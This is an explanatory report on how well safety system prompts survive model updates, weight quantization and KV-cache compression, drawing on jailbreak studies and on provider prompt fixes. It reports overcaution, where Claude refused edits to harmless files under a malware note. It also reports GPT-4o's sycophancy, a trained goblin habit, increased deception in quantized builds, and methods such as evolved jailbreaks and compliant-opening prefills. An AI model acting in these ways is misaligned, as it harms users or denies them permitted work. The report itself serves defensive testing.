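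If safety rules behave in the same way, a written rule should usually survive an update better than a habit the old model happened to have. This weakens the patch view's case for deleting a prompt once the model no longer needs it. Yang and colleagues found that models met requirements from developers' existing prompts about 65% of the time without being told. Stating a requirement the current model already meets brings no measurable gain, but it may matter on the next model. Deployers can't write down every rule, though, because performance dropped by up to 19% as the number of stated requirements grew. It would make sense to keep the rules whose failure would do the most harm.

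### Newer models are not always safer without a prompt

Even if a safety prompt reduces harmful answers by the same proportion on a new model, more can get through than before, because the new model may behave worse without the prompt. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models with no safety prompt. A search program evolved new jailbreaks against each model, keeping the most successful one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The attack success rates were 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. If a safety prompt had halved the rates for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the rate would still have risen from 9.5% to about 17% between them.

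The evidence for the rise is suggestive but not conclusive. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, too few to show a statistically significant difference. The models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so size changed along with the generation. But all three runs on Gemma 3 gave higher rates than any run on Gemma 2. Gemma 3 also did worst on 400 plain harmful requests, with 11.3% against 5.2% for Gemma 2. A larger judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels it checked, so the exact rates are less reliable than the models' ranking.

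The kinds of harm that attacks produced also changed. The success rate of attacks about cybercrime fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4. For misinformation, the rate rose from 17% on Gemma 2 to 80% on Gemma 3, but was still 53% on Gemma 4. A safety prompt written for an old model's worst category could mostly address a problem that the new model no longer has.

Old attacks also failed to show how vulnerable the new model was. Attacks developed against other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, while attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time. Gemma 3 was the least safe of the four models, but a deployer who replayed a stored set of jailbreaks after the update would have seen few of them succeed.

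Other model families have also improved unevenly, again in tests without a safety prompt. Shen and colleagues found that Qwen3 models could be less safe than the older Qwen2.5. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) found in *Robustness Over Time* that one later version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor but was more easily misled in classification tasks and by false answers. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A prompt that urged Sonnet 4.6 to be careful could therefore make Sonnet 5 refuse even more harmless requests.

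Some apparent regressions come from how attack success is measured. Niloy and Rahaman used a phrase-matching judge, which showed attack success rising from 16.8% on Llama-3-8B to 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. A second judge, which assessed the content of the answers, gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. The first judge had counted at least 49 of the newer model's refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly apostrophes.

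## How providers treat their own prompt fixes

Anthropic and OpenAI also correct faults by adding text to a prompt, but unlike most deployers, they can retrain the model afterwards. Some of these fixes are public, as is what later happened to them. Most of the public fixes concern style, and a few concern safety. Neither company has published how often the fault occurred with and without the added text, so these cases show how providers use prompt fixes but not how well the fixes work.

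### Claude's system prompts, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, so outsiders can compare versions. Most explanations for the changes are guesses by these outsiders.

Claude 4's prompt, from 2025, was nearly identical to Claude 3.7's, but Anthropic had removed hotfixes such as the one on counting letters. Claude 4 could still count the r's in "strawberry" without it, though one correct answer is weak evidence that Anthropic had fixed the fault through training. Anthropic also added an instruction not to open a reply by praising the user's question, probably because of OpenAI's trouble with flattery about a month earlier. It added another to refuse to write code with malicious uses, even if the user gave an educational reason.

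This turnover continued in 2026. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two models that Anthropic released in February and April. Willison's *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) and Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) both cover the prompt changes between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two models in a separate Claude family. The table lists some of the changes.

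| Instruction | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Removed in Opus 4.7 | Willison: presumably the new model no longer had the habit |
| Avoid the same three words | Added in Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's prompt: they "come off as disingenuous". Breunig: the habit was hard to train out, or Anthropic noticed it too late |
| Donald Trump is the current US president | Removed in Opus 4.7 | Willison: the model's own knowledge now runs to January 2026 |
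| Do not tell someone that self-harm works or helps | Added in Fable 5.1 | Breunig: training is hard to get right when safety conflicts with affirming the user |
| Do not encourage the user to keep talking to Claude | Removed in Fable 5.1 | Breunig: perhaps conversations ended too abruptly, or people used Claude less |

The three discouraged words count against the idea that a prompt fix goes away permanently once training corrects the behavior. Anthropic may have trained the habit out of Opus and then found it again in Fable, or it may have removed the line in April for some other reason. A deployer who followed Anthropic in deleting the line and later moved to Fable 5.1 would have had good reason to restore it.

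Anthropic has mostly expanded the safety rules in its prompts. Opus 4.7's prompt has a much longer section on child safety, which requires Claude to treat every later request in a conversation with "extreme caution" after one refusal on those grounds, so a single mistaken refusal could affect the rest of the conversation. A new section on disordered eating forbids specific numbers for diet or exercise if the user shows signs of it. Fable 5.1's prompt adds a paragraph on illegal drugs that allows warnings about overdoses and dangerous combinations but forbids dosing instructions. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains its models on rules like the one about self-harm, and describes the prompt as an extra nudge. If that is right, Anthropic uses both prompts and training to address serious harms, and keeps the prompt rules after training.

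Some prompt changes are made for reasons other than a fault in the model. Fable 5.1's prompt contains a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. The section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts the timing is a coincidence. Anthropic also sometimes updates a prompt without releasing a new model. It updated Opus 4's prompt twice, and Haiku 4.5's in January 2026, three months after the original.

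A deletion from a published prompt also doesn't prove that the provider dropped the instruction. Fable 5's prompt included rules for when Claude could use a tool that ends abusive conversations, and Fable 5.1's published prompt does not mention the tool. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described detailed rules for its use and attributed them to a separate block of instructions that Anthropic does not publish. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one was specific enough to suggest that Anthropic had moved the rules elsewhere, and it may have moved other missing lines too.

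### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI treated this as a possible safety problem because it could harm users' mental health or make them emotionally over-reliant on the model.

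The sycophancy came from the training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

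OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI first changed the system prompt late that night to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems.

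OpenAI does not explain why it then did a full rollback, or say how well the prompt edit had worked. Its use of the word "much" implies that some of the problem remained. The company also had an older version of the model without the fault, so it had little reason to keep relying on an instruction that worked against the model's training. The edit was useful mainly because it was fast, and OpenAI began replacing it the next day.

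The episode also shows that users can infer little about a model from its name. The April release was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new training. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and later admitted that the release notes had too little detail. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not cover sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. It has since promised to add a sycophancy test and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

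### The goblin instruction in Codex

A more trivial fault has the best documented history. In April 2026 users noticed that the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, included an instruction for GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, gremlins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which makes an exception only for creatures "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

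OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a feature that let users choose its personality. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt with an instruction to use playful language, and OpenAI trained the model to follow that prompt. The reward signal for that training gave higher scores to answers with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score an answer with "goblin" or "gremlin" above an answer to the same problem without either word.

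Responses written with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. During training, however, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in further training, which probably reinforced its use of these words.

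OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so when employees noticed goblins in early tests of the model, OpenAI added the instruction to Codex's prompt. OpenAI itself describes the instruction as a stopgap for a model it could not retrain in time, whereas outsiders have to guess the reasons for most of the lines in Claude's prompts.

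This case shows that behaviour trained under one prompt can appear without it. Meta used this effect deliberately in training Llama 2, but the goblins spread by accident, and a provider could spread an unsafe habit the same way. The fix was also limited to one product. The instruction is part of Codex, so a developer who built something else on GPT-5.5 would presumably have got the habit without the correction. The same would apply to the self-harm rule in Claude's prompt, since Anthropic wrote that prompt for its own apps. A provider's product can therefore behave better than the model it sells to deployers.

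OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, so anyone can run the same tasks with and without it and measure its effect. Providers rarely make this comparison so easy.

### When instructions written for an older model do harm

Anthropic warns that old instructions can cause trouble in a new model, as well as become unnecessary. When it released Opus 4.7, the company said that prompts written for older models might give unexpected results because the new model takes instructions more literally, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* lists changes in default behaviour for people who had tuned their prompts to Opus 4.6. For example, the new model writes shorter answers to simple questions, so anyone who needs a particular length has to ask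 for it.

The problem seems to have been worse with Fable 5 and Opus 5. Many developers had written skills, which are stored instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of task. Breunig reports that older skills "kind of broke" on these models and that Anthropic advised people to dramatically simplify or remove them. The reviewer Mike Taylor got terrible slides from Fable with a presentation skill, and much better ones after he deleted a good part of its instructions.

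Breunig suspects that better instruction following is the cause and points to a change in Anthropic's own prompt. Fable 5's prompt called for one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task, and five to ten for deeper research. Fable 5.1's prompt says only to use as many as the answer needs. The model may have been following the numbers too rigidly, though Breunig also allows that Anthropic may have trained the newer model to judge better how many searches to run.

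Breunig's first explanation, if right, complicates the carry-over view, which predicts that a safety prompt works better on a model that follows instructions better. Deployers often word a rule more strictly than they mean it because a weaker model keeps ignoring it. A model that obeys the rule exactly may then refuse harmless requests, and the level does not measure those refusals.

Something like this may have happened with a safety reminder from Anthropic. A developer using Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, complained that the service attached a note about malware every time Claude read a file. The note told Claude to consider whether the file was malware, then told it that it "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code", without adding "if the file is malware". According to the developer, who paid for each failed session, Claude would conclude that a harmless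 file was harmless and still refuse to edit it.

It is tempting to blame a newer, more literal model, and there is some support for that:

- Bolt, a service for building software with AI, told its users that Opus 4.7 sometimes commented on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign", and sometimes stopped before finishing a task. It suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until a fix was ready. Bolt called the fault a formatting issue in the model's output and did not name a cause.
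- Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.117 of Claude Code, its coding tool, mention a bug in helper agents that ran on a different model from the main agent. They wrongly flagged file reads with a malware warning. This suggests that Claude Code handled the warning differently for different models, though the notes do not say so.

This does not prove that an older model interpreted the same note correctly. The developer did not say which version of Claude was running, and Opus 4.7 may have become more suspicious of code in general. A fair test would give both models the same harmless files, with and without the note, and count how many edits each refused. Whatever the result, the note was badly worded, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed with a model that interpreted it as Anthropic intended.

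A new instruction can also do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints that Claude Code had got worse and found three causes. One was a system prompt addition that limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, which cut Claude Code's score on Anthropic's internal evaluations by 3 percent, according to *Anthropic publishes Claude Code post‑mortem and issues fixes* (2026). Another was that Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 to make the tool respond faster. It restored the old default on April 7 after users objected. The model's name stayed the same throughout. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* adds that the company had fixed all three causes by April 20 and that customers who used the models directly through the API were not affected.

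### What the migration guide leaves to the deployer

Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the move from Fable 5 as "mostly drop-in". Its automated tool changes the model's name throughout a developer's code, updates settings that no longer work, and lists what to check by hand. Most of the incompatibilities it describes are easy to notice because the new model rejects the request with an error, but a safety prompt that has lost its effect produces no error.

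Fable 5 let a developer force the model to call a chosen tool, meaning a piece of outside software. Fable 5.1 does not allow this, and Anthropic's guide recommends naming the tool in the instructions instead. If a deployer had forced the model to call a screening tool at the start of every conversation, the update would reduce that guarantee to a request in a prompt. One setting makes tool calls follow the right format but does not guarantee that the model makes them. An update can therefore turn a firm control into a prompt-based fix, even for a deployer who had followed the advice to avoid relying on prompts.

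Fable 5.1 also runs with classifiers that can decline a request, and a developer can have another model answer the declined ones. The deployer's safety prompt then has to work on that second model too, for requests that the first model's safeguards have already flagged as risky. Testing the prompt only on Fable 5.1 would not show whether it does.

### Providers have a way out that deployers lack

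The patch view fits how both companies seem to handle stylistic quirks, and OpenAI's account of the goblins supports it directly. It fits Anthropic's safety rules less well. Anthropic controls how its models are trained, but it has still made the safety sections of Claude's prompt longer. If it expected training to make those sections unnecessary soon, it would presumably be deleting more of them.

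Supporters of the carry-over view can point out that most of the text survives each update, since Claude 4's prompt was nearly the same as Claude 3.7's. But a provider may keep a line because it works or because nobody has checked it, and the only way to find out is to test the model without it. The number of edits that accompany each new model gives the pairing view some support, and Breunig reaches the same practical conclusion, that anyone who depends on a prompt needs a way to measure how a new model affects it. This evidence is indirect, and the previous section's comparisons between models are more direct evidence of whether a prompt's effect carries over.

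Deployers differ from providers mainly in what they can do after the patch. OpenAI could write an instruction on Sunday and replace the model on Monday. It could also leave the goblin instruction in place knowing that it had already corrected the training for later models. A deployer who rents a model can retrain it only through whatever fine-tuning the provider offers, and has no say in which faults the provider fixes next. The provider will probably address a fault that affects millions of ChatGPT users, but it may not address one that affects a single company's medical assistant. In that case, the deployer has to keep the prompt that was meant to be temporary for as long as the product runs.

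Going back to an older model is sometimes possible, as Bolt's advice to its users shows, but only while the provider still offers that model. After that, the deployer has to make the prompt work on the replacement model or find a safeguard outside the model.

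## Weight quantization

A deployer who runs an open model on their own hardware does not have to accept a provider's updates, but they will often run a compressed copy. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The model you audit is not the model you ship* that almost every large language model with a broad audience is quantized. Developers evaluate the full-precision model, and people rarely recheck the compressed one. Researchers have started testing compressed models, but most of their studies send harmful requests with no safety prompt. Those studies measure H(M), the model's own rate of harmful answers, and give only indirect evidence about a prompt's gain.

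### How rounding to four bits works

Quantization software divides each matrix of weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale, s. In the simple format Q4_0, described by Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, a block has 32 weights. The software divides each weight w by s, rounds the result to a whole number q between −8 and 7, and stores q in four bits. The model later recovers an approximate weight, ŵ, by multiplying back:

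- q = round(w / s)
- ŵ = s × q

Here is a block of four weights with a scale of 0.10, which makes the largest weight fit the highest code.

| Weight w | w / s | Stored q | Recovered ŵ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.04 |

The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the rounding errors partly cancel, and the sum changes only from 0.68 to 0.70. If the third input is −1 instead, the errors reinforce each other, and the sum changes from 0.60 to 0.70. The same rounding can therefore cause an error five times as large for one set of inputs as for another.

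With eight bits, the codes run up to 127, so the steps in this block would be about 18 times smaller. Kurt gives a rule of thumb that each extra bit cuts the error variance to a quarter. In the 4-bit builds that Kaya tested, the rounding error in a typical matrix was about 9% of the size of the matrix.

Three names come up often:

- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. It supports many levels of rounding, including a 4-bit scheme called Q4_K_M.
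- AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most to the model's calculations, and rescales them so that rounding damages them less.
- GPTQ also uses sample text, and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the errors so far.

An attacker can exploit rounding by preparing a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it, but the studies below concern ordinary quantization.

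### Two models that shifted in opposite directions

Kaya compared 4-bit and 8-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B with their 16-bit originals. Every build of a model received the same requests, with no safety prompt. Each build always generated its most likely next token, so the answers did not vary by chance. Another language model judged whether each reply complied with the request.

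The 8-bit builds were a control. They predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but between 65% and 93% of their replies to harmful requests were worded differently, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the requests. Some replies became harmful and others became harmless, so the overall rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 points. Kaya therefore checked whether the overall rate had changed.

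The 16-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 180 of 400 jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit version with 139, a drop of 10.3 percentage points. The 8-bit version's rate was only 1.3 points below the 16-bit version's, a difference that could easily be chance.

The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.4 for both builds, while c fell from about 0.6 to 0.3. These values are approximate because the judge used different rubrics for harmful and harmless requests. Rounding seems to have made the model refuse more without making it better at telling which requests were harmful, much like the system prompts that stressed refusing in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. Adding a safety prompt to such a build could increase over-refusal further.

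In a different test, Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. The share of replies that went on to harmful content rose from 18.0% before quantization to 24.2% after. Someone who holds the weights doesn't need this method, since they can remove the safety training directly, but it measures how easily a refusal can be overcome.

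Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written which. Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points by those labels. This is higher than the judge's figure mainly because most replies were cut off at 128 tokens, and the judge tended to require the harmful content itself, while Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to provide it. Kaya's figure is also less certain, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33 points, and it rests on one person's labels. The 4-bit build was worse by both methods.

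Each of these two models shifted in only one of the two tests, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either. A deployer who had tested Qwen2.5-3B only with jailbreaks would have missed its shift.

### Why the pattern of the errors matters

Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding might have pushed each model the same way. To check, Kaya used the actual rounding errors, E, to make altered copies of the original weights, W. The 4-bit build is equivalent to W + E. One copy reversed the sign of every error, giving W − E. Two more had the errors at half and twice their real size. Three had the same errors shuffled within each block, and three had random noise of the same overall size.

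| Errors added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, half size | +2.7 points | −5.8 points |
| Real errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real errors, double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The pattern of the errors determines which way the model moves, and their size affects how far. Mirrored errors pushed both models in the opposite direction from the real build, and the shifts from the six other copies averaged close to zero. If only size mattered, the mirrored and shuffled copies would have shifted about as far as the real build and in the same direction. Larger versions of the real errors produced larger shifts.

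The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. The three shuffled copies of Llama-3.2-3B shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, on average about half the real shift, so part of the effect may come from something that shuffling preserves. The mirrored results are not statistically significant on their own, though each differs clearly from the real build's result.

Each quantization method produces a different pattern of errors, which would explain why builds with about the same number of bits behave differently. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 16 points. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, and in an earlier audit that Kaya cites, no Q4_K_M build's refusal rate changed by more than three points. The pairing view therefore looks right for the models'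 own refusals at four bits. The carry-over view fits the 8-bit results better, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly once Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Kaya recommends eight bits wherever memory permits.

Kaya's models are small, and other studies of models' own refusals have often found less change at four bits. In *Silent Alarm* (2026), Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and none gave more harmful answers at four bits than at 16. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), AWQ changed two models' rates of unsafe answers by less than two points. These results are reassuring about plain requests but less so about jailbreaks, where Kaya found the largest drop.

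### The refusal direction survives, but behaviour can still change

To find the mechanism that produces refusals, researchers record a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, while it reads harmful requests and while it reads harmless ones. They average the states for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the model's state makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing the direction makes it answer harmful ones.

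Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated the refusal direction in two Llama chat models before and after compression. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After 8-bit quantization or AWQ, the similarity was between 0.99 and 0.996, an angle of about 5 to 8 degrees. Pruning, which deletes weights, changed the direction much more, with similarities as low as 0.34.

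Chhabra and Khalili suggest that this is why quantized models stay safer than pruned ones. But they compared attack success only for the original and pruned models, so they did not check whether the quantized ones still refused as often. They also report 50% compression for every method. For a 16-bit model that would mean eight bits, so the finding may not apply to four-bit quantization.

Even if the refusal direction stays the same, the model's state can shift along it. Kaya measured this position just before each reply. In the test with supplied openings, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B had moved away from refusal, which matched its behaviour. However, the MXFP4 build had moved nearly as far without giving more harmful replies. With jailbreaks, the 4-bit build moved even further from refusal, but its behaviour did not change significantly. For Llama-3.2-3B, the copy with doubled errors refused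 the most even though it had moved away from refusal.

Prosvirnin and colleagues found a similar gap between internal measurements and answers. They counted words related to danger and refusal among those the model was internally ready to use before it replied. At four bits, this signal separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before quantization in Gemma 2 9B and in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. In all three ordinarily trained Qwen3 models, words related to compliance became relatively more common for harmful requests. They call growing compliance with dangerous requests the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their behavioural tests showed no increase in harmful answers.

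This research gives some reason to expect a safety prompt to keep working after quantization. Zheng and colleagues found that such prompts rely on the model's existing ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which quantization mostly seems to preserve. But the prompt must also move the model far enough towards refusal, and none of these measurements shows whether it still does once the model is quantized.

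### Following instructions after quantization

A safety prompt is an instruction, so it will probably help less if quantization makes a model worse at following instructions. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Kurt reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.9 at 16 bits. Three 3-bit versions scored 73.9, 77.2 and 79.1, and the lowest score came from the most heavily compressed one.

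Two-bit quantization is riskier. In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the IFEval score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 28.3 to 24.4 with one method and to 15.3 with another. The smaller Phi-4-mini lost much of its ability to follow instructions. A repair to the quantized model restored that ability when the tests used the chat template but not when they used plain text, so the same compressed weights can look sound or damaged depending on the prompt template.

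In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested instruction-following and safety on the same builds of Qwen3-4B, with 300 requests per test. INT4 in the table is a plain 4-bit format.

| Build | Instructions followed | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 83.3% | 14.7% | 42.7% |
| 8-bit | 80.3% | 13.3% | 47.0% |
| AWQ | 77.7% | 11.0% | 45.3% |
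| INT4 | 82.3% | 19.0% | 53.7% |

The AWQ build followed the fewest instructions but also complied with the fewest harmful requests. The INT4 build followed instructions almost as well as the original but did worst on both safety tests. Only its 11-point rise in deception is clearly too large to be chance, but a deployer still can't take a good instruction-following score as proof that refusals are intact, based on these results.

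Agnihotri and colleagues did not compare results with and without a safety prompt, so the figures do not measure its effect. Every request also included five worked examples, which few real users would supply.

When quantization severely damages a model, its incoherent answers can be mistaken for compliance. After Agnihotri and colleagues rounded the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to INT4, the share of harmful requests it was counted as fulfilling rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But a separate check marked 42% of its answers as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% before, so some of the answers counted as fulfilling harmful requests may have been unusable.

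These benchmarks also don't test whether a model follows a safety prompt when a user asks for the opposite, which is the hardest thing the prompt has to achieve. In IFEval, the user doesn't contest instructions such as word limits. A model could remain good at following such instructions while getting worse at following a safety prompt that the user opposes.

The length of the prompt and the reply could also matter. A deployer's system prompt may run to thousands of words, and *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found average performance losses on long tasks of 0.2% and 0.8% with two 8-bit methods and 1.8% with 4-bit AWQ. *LFQ* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that low-bit models can match the original on basic tests of understanding but lose quality in longer answers. Checking only the first line of a reply could therefore miss a refusal that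 breaks down later.

### Testing a safety prompt on a quantized model

None of these studies isolates the effect of weight quantization on how much a safety prompt helps. The closest is a comparison of jailbreak defences in *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it runs). With the self-reminder, no attack succeeded on either of two sets of harmful requests.

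The self-reminder stopped every attack on the quantized model, but how much it improved safety is unclear. The comparison gives attack success rates of 28.1% and 25.0% without a defence, but elsewhere Li and colleagues report those same figures for the 16-bit model, and 32.5% and 28.0% for the quantized one. They give no result for the self-reminder on the 16-bit model. If it stopped every attack there too, its gain would be about three or four points larger on the quantized model, only because that model was more vulnerable without a defence. They also don't report how often the self-reminder caused the model to refuse harmless requests.

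Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantized but Deceptive?* that short instructions can still steer quantized models, though they tested truthfulness rather than harm. They asked models to label statements as true or false after instructing them to be honest, neutral or dishonest. Answers stayed stable under honest and neutral wordings, but dishonest wordings often led the models to give false answers. This suggests that a deployer's safety prompt may still work on a quantized model, but so may a user's instructions against it.

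*Quantization breaks the format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested GGUF builds by putting compliant openings into the model's side of the conversation. Kaya reports that failures at two bits were concentrated in the smallest models. The test, like Kaya's own with supplied openings, examines how easily someone can bypass a refusal, not how much a safety prompt adds.

An experimenter would isolate the change in gain by filling in the table below, using the same requests and judge throughout. Q is the quantized build of model M.

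| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | H(M) | H(M,s) | H(M) − H(M,s) |
| Quantized | H(Q) | H(Q,s) | H(Q) − H(Q,s) |

The effect of quantization on the gain is the quantized model's gain minus the original's. In Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B, the rates without the prompt were 45.0% for the original and 34.8% for the quantized model. If a safety prompt lowered both rates to 20%, the gain would fall from 25 points to about 15, but users would be no worse off. If the prompt instead lowered the original's rate to 20% and the quantized model's only to 30%, quantization would have made the product more dangerous, even though the quantized model refused more often when tested without the prompt.

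The experiment would need many prompts. With 400 prompts, Kaya's estimate of Llama-3.2-3B's shift had a margin of about four points either way. A change in gain is the difference between two such shifts, so its margin would be about five and a half points if the two estimates were independent and equally noisy. Reducing that to under three points would take about 1,600 prompts.

It would also need harmless requests, to detect over-refusal, and an 8-bit build as a control. It should include more than one 4-bit method, since AWQ and Q4_K_M gave different results on the same model. Every build should also receive exactly the same input. Kaya switched programs to test Q4_K_M but entered the prompts as token IDs, so the second program could not wrap them in a different template. A deployer who downloads a GGUF file and changes software at the same time has no such assurance, and might blame quantization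 for a failure caused by a misplaced safety prompt.

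## Compression of the KV cache

Compressing the KV cache changes a model's stored record of the safety prompt but, unlike rounding, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The evidence is also more direct than it is for rounding, because one study tested a safety prompt on nine models before and after compression.

A model reads the system prompt once. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them. To write the next token, each layer computes another list, the query q, and compares it with the stored keys. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result:

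- output = softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

K and V hold the stored keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. Once the keys and values are stored, the model uses them instead of going back to the text. Rounding the keys can make a layer give a safety rule too little weight, and rounding the values can make the rule's contribution less accurate. Discarding an entry removes that token from the calculation, but some trace of it usually remains because the model had already used it to compute the entries for later tokens.

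### A safety prompt in a rounded cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the KV caches of nine open chat models with 3.8 to 47 billion parameters and kept the weights at 16 bits. They sent each model 520 harmful requests, with and without a system prompt telling it to "refuse any request involving illegal activity, violence, or harmful content". They also rounded the system prompt's cache entries. A classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or compliance.

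Their measure is the share of full-precision refusals that turn into compliance:

- flip rate = requests refused at 16 bits but answered after rounding ÷ requests refused at 16 bits

Each cell below gives the flip rate without the safety prompt, then with it. The "sensitive layers" column comes from a separate test and counts the layers where rounding only that layer's cache to 3 bits flipped more than 10% of refusals.

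| Model | Sensitive layers | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 of 32 | 15.2% → 0.6% | 17.1% → 2.7% | 79.9% → 44.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 19 of 32 | 12.5% → 0.8% | 12.8% → 2.1% | 95.0% → 72.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 33 of 48 | 5.4% → 0.2% | 20.1% → 3.1% | 83.1% → 71.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 of 32 | 4.8% → 0.0% | 43.7% → 25.6% | 98.2% → 89.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 of 40 | 0.2% → 0.0% | 1.0% → 0.2% | 47.1% → 14.3% |
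| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 90.3% → 79.9% | 80.6% → 83.4% | 79.6% → 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 32 | 0.8% → 0.2% | 1.7% → 0.2% | 58.1% → 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5 of 30 | 3.7% → 1.4% | 51.6% → 11.1% | 85.5% → 91.6% |
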